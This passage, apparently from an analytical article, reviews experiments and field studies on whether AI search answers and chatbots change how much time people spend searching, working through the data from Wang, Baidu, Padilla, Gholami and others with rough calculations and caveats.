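People with only the chat took about 30% longer than those with menus and were less satisfied. They also valued their chosen event less than people who had both, though the difference between them and people with only menus could be due to chance. Newer models did no better than an older one, but all the models received the same list of events and differed only in how they worded the reply.

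Allu and Kagan give two reasons for the poor results. Without a menu, people had to guess what the catalogue contained, so they searched too narrowly or asked for events it didn't have. They also spent their effort writing requests and waiting for replies, then often picked one of the first suggestions. The lower valuations came mainly from people who were browsing. Those who wanted a particular artist, venue or team valued their choices about as highly with the chat as with the other designs.

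The results don't conflict, because the car task had one right answer and a clear rule for finding it, whereas choosing an event depends on taste and on knowing what is available. AI answers are more likely to save time when a person can state exactly what they want. The design with both menus and chat took about as long as menus alone, and it is more like an AI Overview above ordinary links than like AI Mode. But Allu and Kagan tested a ticket catalogue, so their times can't be applied to web search.

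### Time on live search engines

Wang and colleagues' experiment gives the best randomised evidence on time in AI Mode. Sending people's Google searches there for a week reduced search sessions by about 0.92 a day, from an average of 4.0, and lengthened the average session by 0.43 minutes, according to Search Engine Journal's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*. Whether total time rose or fell depends on how long sessions lasted before. If the average session lasted *L* minutes, daily search time changed

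**from 4.0 × *L* to 3.08 × (*L* + 0.43)**

The two are equal when *L* is about 1.4 minutes. If sessions were longer than that, people spent less time searching on Google. With five-minute sessions, for example, the daily total would fall from 20 minutes to about 16.7. The calculation is rough because it uses averages for people who search very different amounts.

Time spent on Google could fall even if people did not finish sooner. More participants used rival search engines during the experiment, so some of their searching may have moved there, and some people may have given up.

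The Chinese search engine Baidu tested its own AI search on 1% of its live traffic. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) reports these changes compared with its existing search engine:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Daily active users | +1.85% |
| Page views | +1.04% |
| Dwell time | +0.52% |
| Rate at which people changed their query | −1.45% |

People reworded their queries less often, which suggests they had less trouble finding what they wanted. The effect on time is unclear because the paper doesn't specify whether dwell time is a total across users or an average per user. Time per daily user fell by about 1.3% (1.0052 / 1.0185) if it is a total, while total time rose by about 2.4% (1.0052 × 1.0185) if it is an average. The paper also doesn't give the length of the test, so the changes could partly reflect curiosity about a new feature.

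Baidu counts longer dwell time as an improvement, although a person who wants a quick answer would prefer to spend less time. In a separate comparison, trained assessors found the AI results better than the old ones for complex queries, but no better for simple ones, such as the height of a mountain. The old results page often showed the answer to simple queries already, so AI could save little time on them.

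### Chatbots and the number of searches

People can also get AI answers from a chatbot instead of a search engine. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, used Comscore's browsing records to follow 2,041 US households that started using chatbots between December 2022 and December 2023. They compared households that had already started with those that had not yet started. Searches fell slowly after adoption, and from about week 20 they were more than 20% lower than before.

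The fall was mainly in informational queries. Neither searches for a single brand name nor the number of search ads people saw declined by a statistically significant amount. People therefore seem to have mostly replaced searches that earned search engines little or nothing directly with chatbots. Most chatbots at the time couldn't look up current web pages or link to them, so people may replace more searches now.

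Padilla and colleagues counted requests for web pages and did not measure time. People switch between tabs and leave pages open while they do other things, so any estimate of minutes depends on arbitrary choices, such as how long a pause can last before a visit counts as over. The study's data also don't include what people typed into chatbots, so a household that makes 20% fewer searches may be asking as many questions as before, or more.

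A later study from Bocconi University measured how households' searching changed when they gained access to ChatGPT Search, which can fetch web pages. According to Search Engine Journal, their searches fell by an average of 3.14 a week, or 9.4%, compared with households that had not used ChatGPT or Claude, and the fall reached 17% after 20 weeks. The average fall was only 4.9% when the researchers compared ChatGPT users who got access early with those who got it later. The smaller figure is probably closer to the effect of access, because households that had not used either chatbot may have differed from ChatGPT users in other ways.

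Even the larger figure implies only a small time saving. If each of the 3.14 searches would have taken two minutes, including time spent on any websites, the household saves about six minutes a week. Two three-minute conversations with ChatGPT would offset that saving.

Gholami and colleagues measured the length of browsing sessions, using software that 308 Chrome users installed in 2025. Sessions with both a search engine and a chatbot were the longest and covered an average of 20.8 different websites, compared with 17.1 for chatbot users' sessions with search alone. Sessions with only a chatbot were shorter and covered about six. People may turn to a second tool when a task is hard, so these differences don't establish that adding a chatbot makes searching slower. Each session also includes everything a person did in the browser until they took a 30-minute break. The median session with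 search but no chatbot lasted nearly two hours, and most of that time was probably not spent searching.

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied how people divide their time online. They used each household's browsing before ChatGPT existed to predict how useful it would be to that household, then compared households with different predictions rather than users with non-users. ChatGPT use substantially increased leisure browsing at home but did not change the time spent on productive tasks.

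According to a Stanford University account (2026), total browsing time rose and efficiency improved by up to 176%. The browsing times alone don't establish an improvement. People may have done more in the same number of minutes, but productive time would also have stayed the same if ChatGPT had made no difference to those tasks. The efficiency figure therefore also depends on assumptions about how much people got done.

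The shift is also surprisingly large. Stanford University reports that the share of time on productive sites fell by 21 percentage points. If that share started at 50% and productive time stayed the same, total browsing would have to rise by about 72% for the share to fall to 29% (50 / 0.29 ≈ 172). The data leave out smartphones, as UCLA Anderson Review notes, so some of the increase could be browsing that people moved from phones to computers.

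### Habits and total time

Timed tasks can't show how AI answers affect weekly search time, because researchers set the number of questions each person answers. At home, people decide for themselves whether a question is worth asking, and they can stop before they have an answer. In the first example, total time went up because the number of tasks rose from 20 to 36 a week, and no timed task would have detected that rise.

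People's habits also change as they learn what a tool does well. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analysed the records of two AI tools for finding scientific papers. By their fourth query, users of the tool that writes reports clicked on the supporting evidence 27% more often than on their first, while users of the tool that lists papers clicked on links 24% less often. Experienced users may therefore spend more time checking evidence with the first tool and less time visiting pages with the second. Some of the change could also come from differences between people who reach a fourth query and those who stop after one.

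In the same records, people seem to tolerate longer delays from some tools than from others. The report tool took about two minutes, and longer waits didn't make its users more likely to leave as long as they stayed under five minutes. Users of the list tool became 10% more likely to leave if results took longer than a minute. A few seconds' delay in an AI Overview could matter more than either of those delays, because people expect an ordinary search to be almost instant.

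No experiment discussed here reports the total time that randomly assigned people spent looking for information across search engines, chatbots and websites. Wang and colleagues came closest by reporting the number and length of search sessions. Agarwal and Sen have not published their results for time on the results page.

Their other figures imply that Overviews saved each person between seven and eight minutes over two weeks, if each avoided visit would have taken one minute. A person saw about 42 Overviews in that time, so the saving would disappear if each one added more than about 11 seconds to the time spent on the results page, which they did not measure.
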